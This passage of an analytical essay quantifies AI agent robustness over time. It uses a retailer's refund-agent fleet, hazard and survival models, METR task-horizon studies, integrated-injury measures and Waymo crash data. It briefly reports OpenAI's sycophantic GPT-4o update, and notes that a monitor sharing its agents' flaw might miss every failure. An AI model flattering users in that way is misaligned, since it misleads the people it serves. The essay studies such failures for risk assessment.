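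Verifying independence is harder. Suppose an agent's error and its checker's oversight each occur on one claim in 1,000. The retailer would need about three million test claims without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that the two coincide on no more than one claim in a million, as independence implies. Strong dependence is easier to detect. If β is 5%, about 60,000 claims would probably reveal at least one joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, their study of safety-critical software at NASA, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

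Using different models can still help if their failures are not fully independent. Suppose the retailer moves 500 of its agents to a second model, and each model has a flaw that makes all its copies fail on one day in 1,000. If the flaws are unrelated, 500 agents fail on about two days in 1,000, and all 1,000 fail on only one day in a million. If half of each model's failures come from a shared cause, all 1,000 fail on one day in 2,000, half as often as with a single model. An ambiguous refund policy, a broken payment service or an overloaded review desk would be a shared cause, whichever models the retailer used.

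## How the time horizon changes the assessment

If all 1,000 refund agents fail together on one day in 1,000, the retailer's risk depends on how long it keeps them running. The chance of at least one such day is 0.7% over a week and 84% over five years. That is why the working definition of robustness includes a time horizon, though people who write about AI use "horizon" for several lengths of time.

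### Task length, deployment period and delay

Task length is how long one piece of work takes. A routine refund might take a member of staff four minutes, while a disputed one might take two hours. An agent has more chances to go wrong during a longer task.

The deployment period is how long the system stays in use. An agent that takes four minutes to handle a refund may be in service for three years. The risk of a faulty update reaching the whole fleet grows with the time in service, and the length of each task has little effect on it.

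The delay before harm appears is the time between a failure and somebody noticing its effects. Suppose the agents start accepting forged receipts and the loss shows up in the accounts 60 days later. A 90-day trial would reveal only the failures that began in its first 30 days. At a daily risk of 0.1%, the chance of a failure during the trial is 8.6%, but the chance that the retailer learns of one before the trial ends is 3%.

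Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, call a program reliable if a disturbance never pushes it beyond a set tolerance. They call it adaptable if it regains its intended behaviour within a set time, however far it strayed at first. Their example is a drone in a gust of wind. If the drone needs a minute to get back on course, it is adaptable under a two-minute limit but not under a 30-second one.

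### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance of failure in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. If hₜ is the hazard on day t, the fleet gets through n days without a failure with probability

S(n) = (1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − hₙ).

S(n) is the survival probability, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − S(n). When the hazard is the same every day, at p, this becomes

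1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one fleet-wide failure in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. Yet the 30-day trial described earlier would miss the flaw 97% of the time. A month without failures puts only a loose upper limit on the hazard.

Reliability engineers often quote the mean time between failures, which for this fleet is 1,000 days. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) recommends this measure and the failure rate for AI systems. The chance of a failure within the first 1,000 days is 63%, so a mean of 1,000 days does not guarantee nearly three years without a failure.

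When the hazard varies and each day's value is small, the daily values can simply be added up:

1 − S(n) ≈ 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)).

Suppose conditions drift away from the tested ones and the daily hazard doubles each quarter, from 0.1% to 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. The daily hazards add up to 1.37 over the year, so the chance of at least one failure is about 75%. A fleet that reaches the last quarter without a failure has a 52% chance of failing in it. If the hazard instead climbs smoothly, doubling every three months from the first day, the sum becomes the integral of the hazard h(t) over the year, and the yearly chance of failure is 86%. In both cases, a trial in the first month would pass about 97% of the time.

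For many machines, the hazard follows a "bathtub curve". It is high at first while defects come to light, low for a long middle period, and higher again as parts wear out. Mishra and colleagues point out that AI models can age much faster than machines because drifting data can quickly make them worse, while an updated version may be better than the original was when new. But an update can also introduce defects, so an agent updated monthly may never reach the low middle of the curve.

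To estimate a changing hazard, researchers follow many systems and measure the share of those still running that fail at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for language-model agents over 20 steps, counting a failure when an agent first makes a claim that ends its run. An agent that reaches step 20 without making such a claim is "censored", meaning that the researchers know only that it lasted 20 steps.

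The method needs many separate histories, but the retailer has only one for faults with a common cause. Running its 1,000 copies for 30 days produces 30,000 agent-days of evidence about independent faults, but only 30 fleet-days of evidence about a flaw they all share.

### When a longer horizon reverses the ranking

Suppose the retailer can choose between a steady fleet, whose daily hazard stays at 0.1%, and a drifting fleet, whose hazard starts at 0.05% and doubles each quarter. The chances of at least one fleet-wide failure are:

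| Time in use | Steady fleet | Drifting fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9% | 4% |
| 6 months | 17% | 13% |
| 9 months | 24% | 27% |
| 12 months | 31% | 50% |

The drifting fleet is safer for about seven and a half months and more dangerous after that. A retailer that chose based on a three-month pilot, even a perfectly accurate one, would pick the worse fleet for a year's use. The same choice would be right if the retailer planned to replace the agents every six months and replacing them reset the hazard.

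### Do agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer?

Most of the data on AI agents and time concern single tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs agents on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that human experts have attempted. For each model, it fits a curve of success against the time the humans needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks. It does not mean that the agent works for two hours (it is usually several times faster than a person) or that anyone can safely leave it alone for that long.

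Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a constant hazard per minute of human working time fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. On this model, success falls with task length t as

S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀),

where the 50% horizon T₅₀ works as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's suggested explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any of them ruins the whole, which would mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

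Humans did not fit this pattern. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of those around 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so at a constant hazard rate they would have completed only 0.4%. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, apparently from halving the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it, so humans exceeded the constant-hazard prediction by more than the essay suggests.

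Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ),

where λ sets the time scale and k the direction of the hazard. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model came out below 1, with most near 0.6, and humans came out at about 0.37. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard on the strength of these fits. They imply another reversal of ranking. If a human and an agent have the same 50% horizon, the agent does better on tasks a tenth as long (84% against 74%), and the human does better on tasks ten times as long (20% against 6%).

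But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of this kind cannot show that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The agent completes 60% of one-hour tasks, so a single half-life would predict 0.6², or 36%, for two-hour tasks. The actual figure is (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 45%, because the easy tasks keep the average up. The overall curve flattens as if the hazard were falling, although the hazard is constant within every task.

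Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's data suggest that tasks do differ this much. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Running the same task twice helps separate the explanations. In the example, two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed 45% of the time, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks. The two-hour rate would be higher than the rate for pairs if the hazard fell within tasks, and lower if it rose. Zhao applied a version of this comparison to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. The newer data were less clear. Three of five strong models showed a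 rise when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, but none of ten did when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed with human testers.

The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which the short chain was the beginning of the long one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps. The largest part of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A long task can therefore be harder from its first step, and someone who records only whether the agent finished could mistake this for a hazard that rises during the task.

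When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to about that of a short chain. The problems were artificial and the models small, but the retailer could cheaply try the same remedy by splitting a long dispute into stages and having someone check each result before the agent goes on.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that this difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

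It is still unclear whether the hazard rises or falls during realistic tasks. Even if this were known, the retailer could not calculate its daily hazard from these studies, because they count failures per minute of human work, and the risk of a faulty update depends on calendar time.

### From 50% success to a usable reliability

No retailer would deploy an agent that mishandles half its refunds. The relevant horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% or 99.9% of the time, and this depends heavily on the assumed curve. For a constant hazard, the horizon at success rate q is

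T_q = T₅₀ · ln(q) / ln(0.5).

The Weibull curve raises the ratio of logarithms to the power 1/k. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, gives another answer. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the three compare as follows, with the log-logistic slope set so that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one:

| Required success | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
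| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 73 seconds |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 7 seconds |

Researchers can check the top rows of this table. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which here means 20 to 30 minutes. They could not measure 95% horizons with any confidence. In Hamilton's fits, the 99% horizon was 20 times shorter under the Weibull than under the log-logistic, and Ord could not choose between them from the data. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could dominate the result. If one task in 100 is impossible because of a set-up error, even a flawless agent scores only 99%.

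The 50% horizon has become harder to measure as models improve. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since May, it has warned that its existing tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models were weaker where success depends on judgement. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

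Horizons on everyday work appear to be shorter. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from converting a general capability score into a task length, and some from internal tasks that were impossible as written. Still, a retailer should measure success on its own disputes before relying on a published horizon.

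### Certifying once or repeatedly

A certificate issued before release describes the hazard on the first day of deployment. In *Position*, which calls for "antifragile" AI safety, Jin and Lee (2025) argue against treating robustness as something a developer can establish once. They reason that surroundings change, that testers' knowledge of the world is incomplete even when nothing changes, and that a system that never meets new challenges can lose its ability to handle them. They also consider regular patching insufficient, because new weaknesses can appear faster than patches. They want systems to improve through controlled exposure to rare events, with stress tests continuing throughout deployment.

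Jin and Lee argue that a once-in-a-decade catastrophe is "almost guaranteed over long horizons", but the survival formula supports this only for very long horizons. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65% over ten years and passes 99% after 44 years. A retailer that retires its agents after a year would face a 10% chance.

If a system's yearly chance of failure never falls below some fixed positive level, it is practically certain to fail given enough time. If that chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that the system ever fails is about 19%. Lifetime risk can therefore stay limited if a system keeps getting safer quickly enough, but no certificate can limit it for a system whose yearly chance of failure stays constant.

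Their formal argument that catastrophes are inevitable is weaker. They define a robustness gap as the difference in value between the best possible strategy and the one that looks best to someone with a distorted picture of the world. They show that, with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distortion that makes this gap catastrophic, but they don't show whether a given developer suffers from it.

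There is a good case for keeping a fixed test. Jin and Lee mention the argument that it makes certification simpler, and it also lets anyone repeat the measurement and compare the results. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the measured horizons of two old GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though none of the models had changed. A retailer that rewrote its test every month could not tell whether a lower score came from worse agents or harder questions.

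The two approaches are compatible. Jin and Lee accept that conventional robustness testing may be enough in stable settings. The retailer could keep its 5,000 old requests as a regression test and add a new set from recent traffic each month. It would also need to put an expiry date on the certificate.

### Choosing the horizon

The next update is a natural expiry date for the assessment, since it replaces the system that the evidence came from. For the refund agents, the horizon could be a few weeks. But the retailer may not know the date in advance, because its model provider can change the serving software without telling it. Some risks also outlast an update, such as false notes in an agent's memory, which pass to the new version unless somebody deletes them.

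The retailer has more control when the horizon ends at the next review. If it accepts a 5% chance of a fleet-wide failure between reviews, it can solve 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n, the number of days between them. At a daily hazard of 0.1%, n is 51 days. At the 0.8% that the drifting example reaches in its last quarter, n is 6 days, so a review schedule that was sensible in January could be far too slow by October.

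Reviews reduce the risk only if they can find and remove its cause. Otherwise, the retailer still has a 30% chance of failure over the year, even if it splits the year into seven periods whose 5% risk looks acceptable. Anyone who approves a deployment one short period at a time should also calculate the risk over the full deployment.

Some effects last longer than the deployment. The retailer can pay a customer whose valid claim its agent refused, though perhaps too late to prevent an overdraft fee. It probably cannot recover money that fraudsters withdrew, and it cannot take back a home address that its agent gave to a customer's violent former partner. For such harms, the time horizon has to extend until the effects end, or for as long as anyone can reasonably trace them.

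A robustness claim needs two dates, the last day on which a failure counts and a later date after which harm from that failure no longer counts. If forged receipts take 60 days to show up in the accounts, a retailer can't tell whether a 90-day claim about its AI agents held until day 150. Until then it has to keep the logs and the staff to read them, even if it switched the agents off on day 90.

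## Adding up injury over time

Hazard rates and survival curves count every failure equally, but failures differ in how much harm they do per hour, how long they last and how many people they reach. A refund agent that wrongly refuses a €20 claim and one that pays fraudsters all night would each count as one failure. OpenAI could have logged its sycophantic GPT-4o update as one failure, although it lasted about five days and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

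Integrated injury combines all of this in one quantity, the harm per unit of time added up over the time horizon:

I(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt.

Here h(t) is the harm per hour at time t (not the hazard, which the survival formulas also call h). It adds up the harm from every copy that is failing at that moment, across everyone those copies affect. If 40 agents are each losing €50 an hour, h(t) is €2,000 an hour, and three hours at that rate add €6,000 to I(T).

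When the rate is constant, the integral is the rate multiplied by the time. But suppose a failing agent loses €50 an hour at first, and the rate doubles every two hours as fraudsters tell one another about it. The agent loses about €60 in the first hour and about €4,470 over ten hours, whereas multiplying the initial rate by ten gives €500. Repairing it after eight hours instead of ten would prevent slightly more than half of the loss.

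The working definition of robustness can now take a formal shape. A system is robust if, under every shift in the set S,

P(I(T) > L) ≤ ε.

S is the stated set of environmental and internal shifts, and T is the time horizon. L is the largest total harm that the assessor will tolerate, and ε is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding L. If harm appears late, T extends to the later of the two dates in the claim. In the claim proposed earlier for the refund agents, T is 90 days (ignoring late harm), L is €100,000, ε is 1%, and S is the list of permitted changes in customers, claims and agents.

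The condition must hold under each shift separately, so the retailer doesn't need to know how likely a wave of fraud is, only how the agents would perform in one. But a single severe shift on the list can make the system fail the condition, however improbable the shift. A combination of shifts needs its own entry in S, since agents may cope with two changes separately but not together.

The formula is slightly broader than the working definition, which covered only correlated failures. Because h(t) includes every failing copy, a thousand isolated errors also count towards L.

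### Equal averages, unequal years

Suppose again that each of the 1,000 refund agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. This time the fault is milder than the €5,000 one considered earlier. A failing agent loses €50 an hour and staff need ten hours to repair it, so each failure costs €500. The expected loss over a year is

1,000 · 0.001 · 365 · €500 = €182,500,

whether the agents fail independently or all together.

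If failures are independent, about 365 occur over the year. The annual loss then has a standard deviation of about €9,500 and falls between roughly €164,000 and €201,000 in 95% of years, a range the retailer can budget for.

If a common cause makes all the agents fail together, each event costs €500,000. No event occurs in 69% of years. In the other 31%, the loss is at least €500,000, and in about 5% of all years it is €1 million or more.

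| | Independent failures | Common cause, ten-hour repair | Common cause, one-hour repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | €182,500 | €182,500 | €18,250 |
| Standard deviation | €9,500 | €302,000 | €30,200 |
| Years without any loss | practically none | 69% | 69% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | €202,000 | €1.07 million | €107,000 |

An insurer that covered hundreds of unrelated retailers could charge each a little over €182,500 and largely ignore the difference between the first two columns. But if the retailers had all bought the same model, the insurer would face the same problem on a larger scale.

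The 90-day claim does distinguish the two fleets. Assume for simplicity that these failure rates hold under every shift in S. The fleet with independent failures would lose about €45,000 in 90 days, with almost no chance of losing more than €100,000. The fleet with the common cause has an 8.6% chance of losing €500,000 or more, far above the permitted 1%.

The last column shows that detecting the fault and stopping the agents within an hour cuts the cost of an event to €50,000. The chance of two events in 90 days is about 0.4%. Two events would bring the loss to €100,000, and three would exceed the limit. The agents fail as often as before, but the fleet now meets the claim.

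This relies on the monitor that raises the alarm. If the monitor misses an event, the full ten hours pass and the loss exceeds the limit. The claim can hold only if the monitor misses no more than about one event in ten. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents and shares the flaw might miss every event.

### Severity scores and tail averages

Integrated injury belongs to an older tradition in risk analysis. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick described risk as a list of triplets, each consisting of something that can go wrong, its likelihood and its consequences. Sorting the list by consequence gives a curve of the chance of exceeding each level of damage. For the refund fleet with the common cause and ten-hour repairs, the chance in a year is 31% for any loss, 5% for a loss of more than €500,000 and 0.6% for a loss of more than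 €1 million. Applying the formal definition means checking one point on such a curve, where the damage equals L.

Rabanser and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick for a simpler calculation. Their safety score for AI agents is

1 − P(violation) · E[severity | violation],

where a violation is a breach of a rule, such as charging the right amount or checking a customer's identity. A language model rates each violation as low, medium or high, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If an agent commits several violations in one task, only the worst counts.

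Kaplan and Garrick warned against reducing risk to probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, as does one that commits high-severity violations in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall reliability average so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare, severe violations.

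The severity scale also covers a very narrow range. One high-severity violation counts as much as four minor ones, but a €20,000 refund error is a thousand times as large as a €20 error. This matters because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in the customer-service tests.

Average severity can rise when an agent improves. Suppose an agent commits eight violations of severity 0.25 and two of severity 1, for an average of 0.4. If its developer eliminates the eight minor ones, the average rises to 1, although the agent now does less harm. The average is therefore useful only alongside the number of violations.

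A tail average looks directly at the worst cases. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied one to the answers that 11 language models gave to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models acted as judges and scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined the scores into a single risk value, which has no upper limit, and then calculated

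CVaR₉₅ = E[risk | risk ≥ VaR₉₅],

where VaR₉₅ is the level that only the worst 5% of answers reach. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average within that 5%, which here means about 45 answers.

Abhishek and colleagues argue that ordinary averages conceal large differences in the tail. Their best example is a modest difference between two models with almost the same average risk. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.45, while their tail averages were 3.50 and 3.78. Ranking all 11 models by tail average instead of ordinary average swaps only these two, so the ordinary average was a good guide to the tail on these prompts. It is a poor guide for the refund fleets, which have identical ordinary averages but tail averages that differ by a factor of five.

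Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 11 models being scored, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the lowest risk score, although the judges did not know which model had written each answer. Abhishek and colleagues say that the scores can be used to compare models but do not estimate real-world rates of harm. The tail of the scores across prompts shows which questions a model answers worst, but not whether 1,000 copies of it will answer them badly on the same day.

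A tail average accounts for how far losses exceed L, which the formal definition does not. A fleet with a 1% chance of losing €100,001 and one with a 1% chance of losing €100 million both satisfy the retailer's claim. The retailer could also limit the tail average, or add a second condition, such as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing more than €1 million.

### Lost performance on a power grid

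Engineers who study resilience already plot a system's performance over time with and without a disturbance, and measure the area between the two curves. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, did this for an AI agent that manages overloaded lines on a small simulated power grid. They disturbed the agent by falsifying the measurements it received, without changing the grid itself. They also recorded how long performance took to reach its lowest point and then to recover.

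Performance took a similar time to reach its low point under each disturbance, averaging between 424 and 480 steps, or 35 to 40 hours at five minutes per step. The area per 1,000 steps varied much more, from about 10 to 146, and did not always grow with the number of faults. It was nearly twice as large when new random errors had a 40% chance of appearing at each step as when they appeared at every step. With only 35 simulated episodes per condition, some of that difference could be chance.

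This area is a poor measure of injury, however, because gains cancel losses. The disturbed agent sometimes did better than the undisturbed one, which reduced the total. A refund agent's unusually good work on Tuesday does not undo the harm it did to a customer on Monday, so h(t) should never be negative.

The area can also understate the worst outcome. When Tjhay and colleagues trained a second AI system to choose the most damaging false measurements, the grid stayed up for less than 30% of its usual time. Yet the area per 1,000 steps was 109, smaller than for the random errors at 40%, probably because a blackout ends the simulation and the hours without electricity are not counted. An injury integral has to continue until the harm stops, even if the system that caused it has shut down.

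### Injury to patients

*From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) proposes a measure that resembles the formal definition. P(harm) is the estimated probability that a patient encounter involving AI leads to an adverse outcome of at least a stated severity within a stated time. Each estimate applies to one version of a model in one workflow, such as triage, and is adjusted for how ill the patients were. The measure aims to detect harm that builds up from many small changes in diagnosis, staff skills or routine, without any dramatic failure.

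P(harm) does not measure how much of the harm the AI caused. Suppose 200 of 10,000 AI-assisted visits (2%) end in an unplanned hospital stay within 30 days. If 1.8% of comparable visits without AI end the same way, the AI accounts for about 20 of the 200 stays. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker acknowledge this limit and say that a causal claim needs a valid comparison group.

Because P(harm) is a probability per encounter, it also doesn't show whether the 200 cases were spread over a year or happened in one week. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker list correlated failures of a vendor's model across several hospitals as one way harm could arise, but they call this part of the framework less mature. The whole framework is a proposal, and they describe its evidence as early and mixed.

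### Injuries per million miles

Robotaxis offer much better data, because thousands of injury crashes among human drivers provide a comparison. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. Based on these figures, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have been in about 58.

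Researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result by another method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports from about 50 million Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 and kept the incidents that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

| Study and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
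|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Teoh and colleagues, all crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The injury rates in the two studies differ by more than a factor of two, partly because Waymo counts every alleged injury. Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS result is based on only 14 injury crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be between 68% and 89%.

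The choice of baseline matters more in individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer. Waymo's human baseline there is 6.71 crashes per million miles, and the IIHS baseline is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving, whereas the IIHS uses the average for the whole urban area. Weighting by district is fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen.

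Critics also object to comparing robotaxis with the average driver, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the objection in its title. In other research, Waymo has used a stricter benchmark, an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes an even stricter one from the safety researcher Phil Koopman, a "careful and competent" driver who would slow down near a school at drop-off time before any child stepped into the road. Crash rates for these ideal drivers can't be calculated, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

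Which of these baselines to use depends on the question. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers they replace, including drunk drivers. To judge whether a particular crash was avoidable, a regulator should instead use the careful driver as the baseline.

The dispute is sharper in New York, where robotaxis would replace many professional drivers. Impact NYC reported that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but significantly more crashes with serious injuries or deaths per mile. Miller (2026) rejects this finding as wrong. The number of serious crashes is in any case very small, and a count of three is compatible with a true rate nearly three times the observed rate.

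Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) says "we don't know", and points to accidents that a human driver would probably have avoided. In 2023, for example, a robotaxi from the now-closed company Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that we should compare how often such accidents happen with how often the cars prevent others. This reply is convincing on total injury from Waymo crashes, but it doesn't extend to other companies, which do not publish their mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

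A crash rate does not measure integrated injury, because it counts crashes rather than injured people. The headline of Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, refers to 841 avoided injuries, but Waymo's figure counts crashes, so a crash that hurts five people counts once. Waymo explains that the federal crash reports give only the most severe injury in each crash.

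Many robotaxis also drive empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Fewer injuries are a benefit whatever the reason, but not all of the reduction is evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, also fell by 82%.

Total injury depends on the number of miles as well as the rate. If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. Waymo miscalculates when it argues that its cars could increase crashes overall only if they raised total traffic by more than 80%. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey adds to the expected number of crashes straight away.

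Finally, some harm involves no collision. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) argues that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger even if the car never hits anything. Things can also go badly wrong for people outside the car. During the San Francisco power cut, stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which its car hit something or was hit, so the delay adds nothing to the injury rate, even if it harmed the patient.

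### Which harms count, and who bears them

Calculating h(t) requires first deciding which harms to count. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the harms counted have changed. Safety engineers traditionally counted harm to human health, mainly physical injury and severe psychological damage, as well as harm to property and the environment. Writers on AI safety have since added new kinds of harm, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction. They have also added milder harms, such as anxiety or dependence on a chatbot.

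For the refund agents, the traditional list would cover stolen money, but probably not a customer's distress after a rude refusal, or the unfairness of refusing Austrians more often than Germans. The retailer could make its agents look much safer by choosing the traditional list. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the wider concept is better. They think it helps that developers now have to state which harms they mean, but they see the resulting disputes within the field as a drawback.

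These harms do not fit easily on one scale. No number of late refunds obviously equals one leaked home address, and a small chance of human extinction would outweigh any number of late refunds on almost any scale. An assessor can avoid some of these comparisons by integrating each kind of harm separately and giving each its own limit. The retailer might tolerate €100,000 in lost money and no more than two leaked addresses. Separate limits weaken the overall guarantee, since five limits with a 1% chance of failure each can add up to a 5% chance that at least one fails. They also don't show which fleet is better when one loses less money and the other leaks fewer addresses.

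When an assessor combines harms, the weights are value judgements and can decide the result. Suppose one fleet causes 100 minor harms and 5 severe ones, and another causes 20 of each. With weights of 0.25 for minor harms and 1 for severe ones, the totals are 30 and 25, so the second fleet looks better. If the weight for minor harms is only 0.01, the totals are 6 and 20.2, and the first fleet looks much better. This is a good reason to publish the weights and test others. It is not a reason to go back to counting failures, because a plain count gives every failure a weight of one, which is also a choice of weights. Fearnley and Habli make a similar point about safety in general, that deciding which risks are acceptable always involves a value judgement.

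A total also does not show who was hurt. Taking €1 from each of 100,000 customers and taking €100,000 from a single customer add the same amount to I(T), but the single customer might lose a home. Money that the agents wrongly withhold from customers can look like a saving if the retailer counts only its own losses.

The remedy is to calculate the integral for each group as well as for everyone, much as accuracy is calculated for each group to find worst-group performance. Each group then has much less data, as the robotaxi studies show. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers, but their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher. The cyclist figure comes from three crashes, and the true rate could be anything from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. It took another 220 million miles of driving to show with much confidence that the cars have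 fewer injury crashes with cyclists. Waymo's newer, larger data set has 9, where human drivers would have had about 65.

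## Why tests on ordinary inputs can understate risk

Measuring rare harms takes a lot of evidence, and most tests of AI systems are small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. Ordinary tests, which don't use inputs chosen to make the system fail, also have problems that adding more cases does not fix.

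### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If each test has a chance p of failing, a clean result has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A system with that rate would fail three million times in a billion uses.

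The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero. The limit is only the highest rate that the tests don't rule out. A single failure in the 1,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

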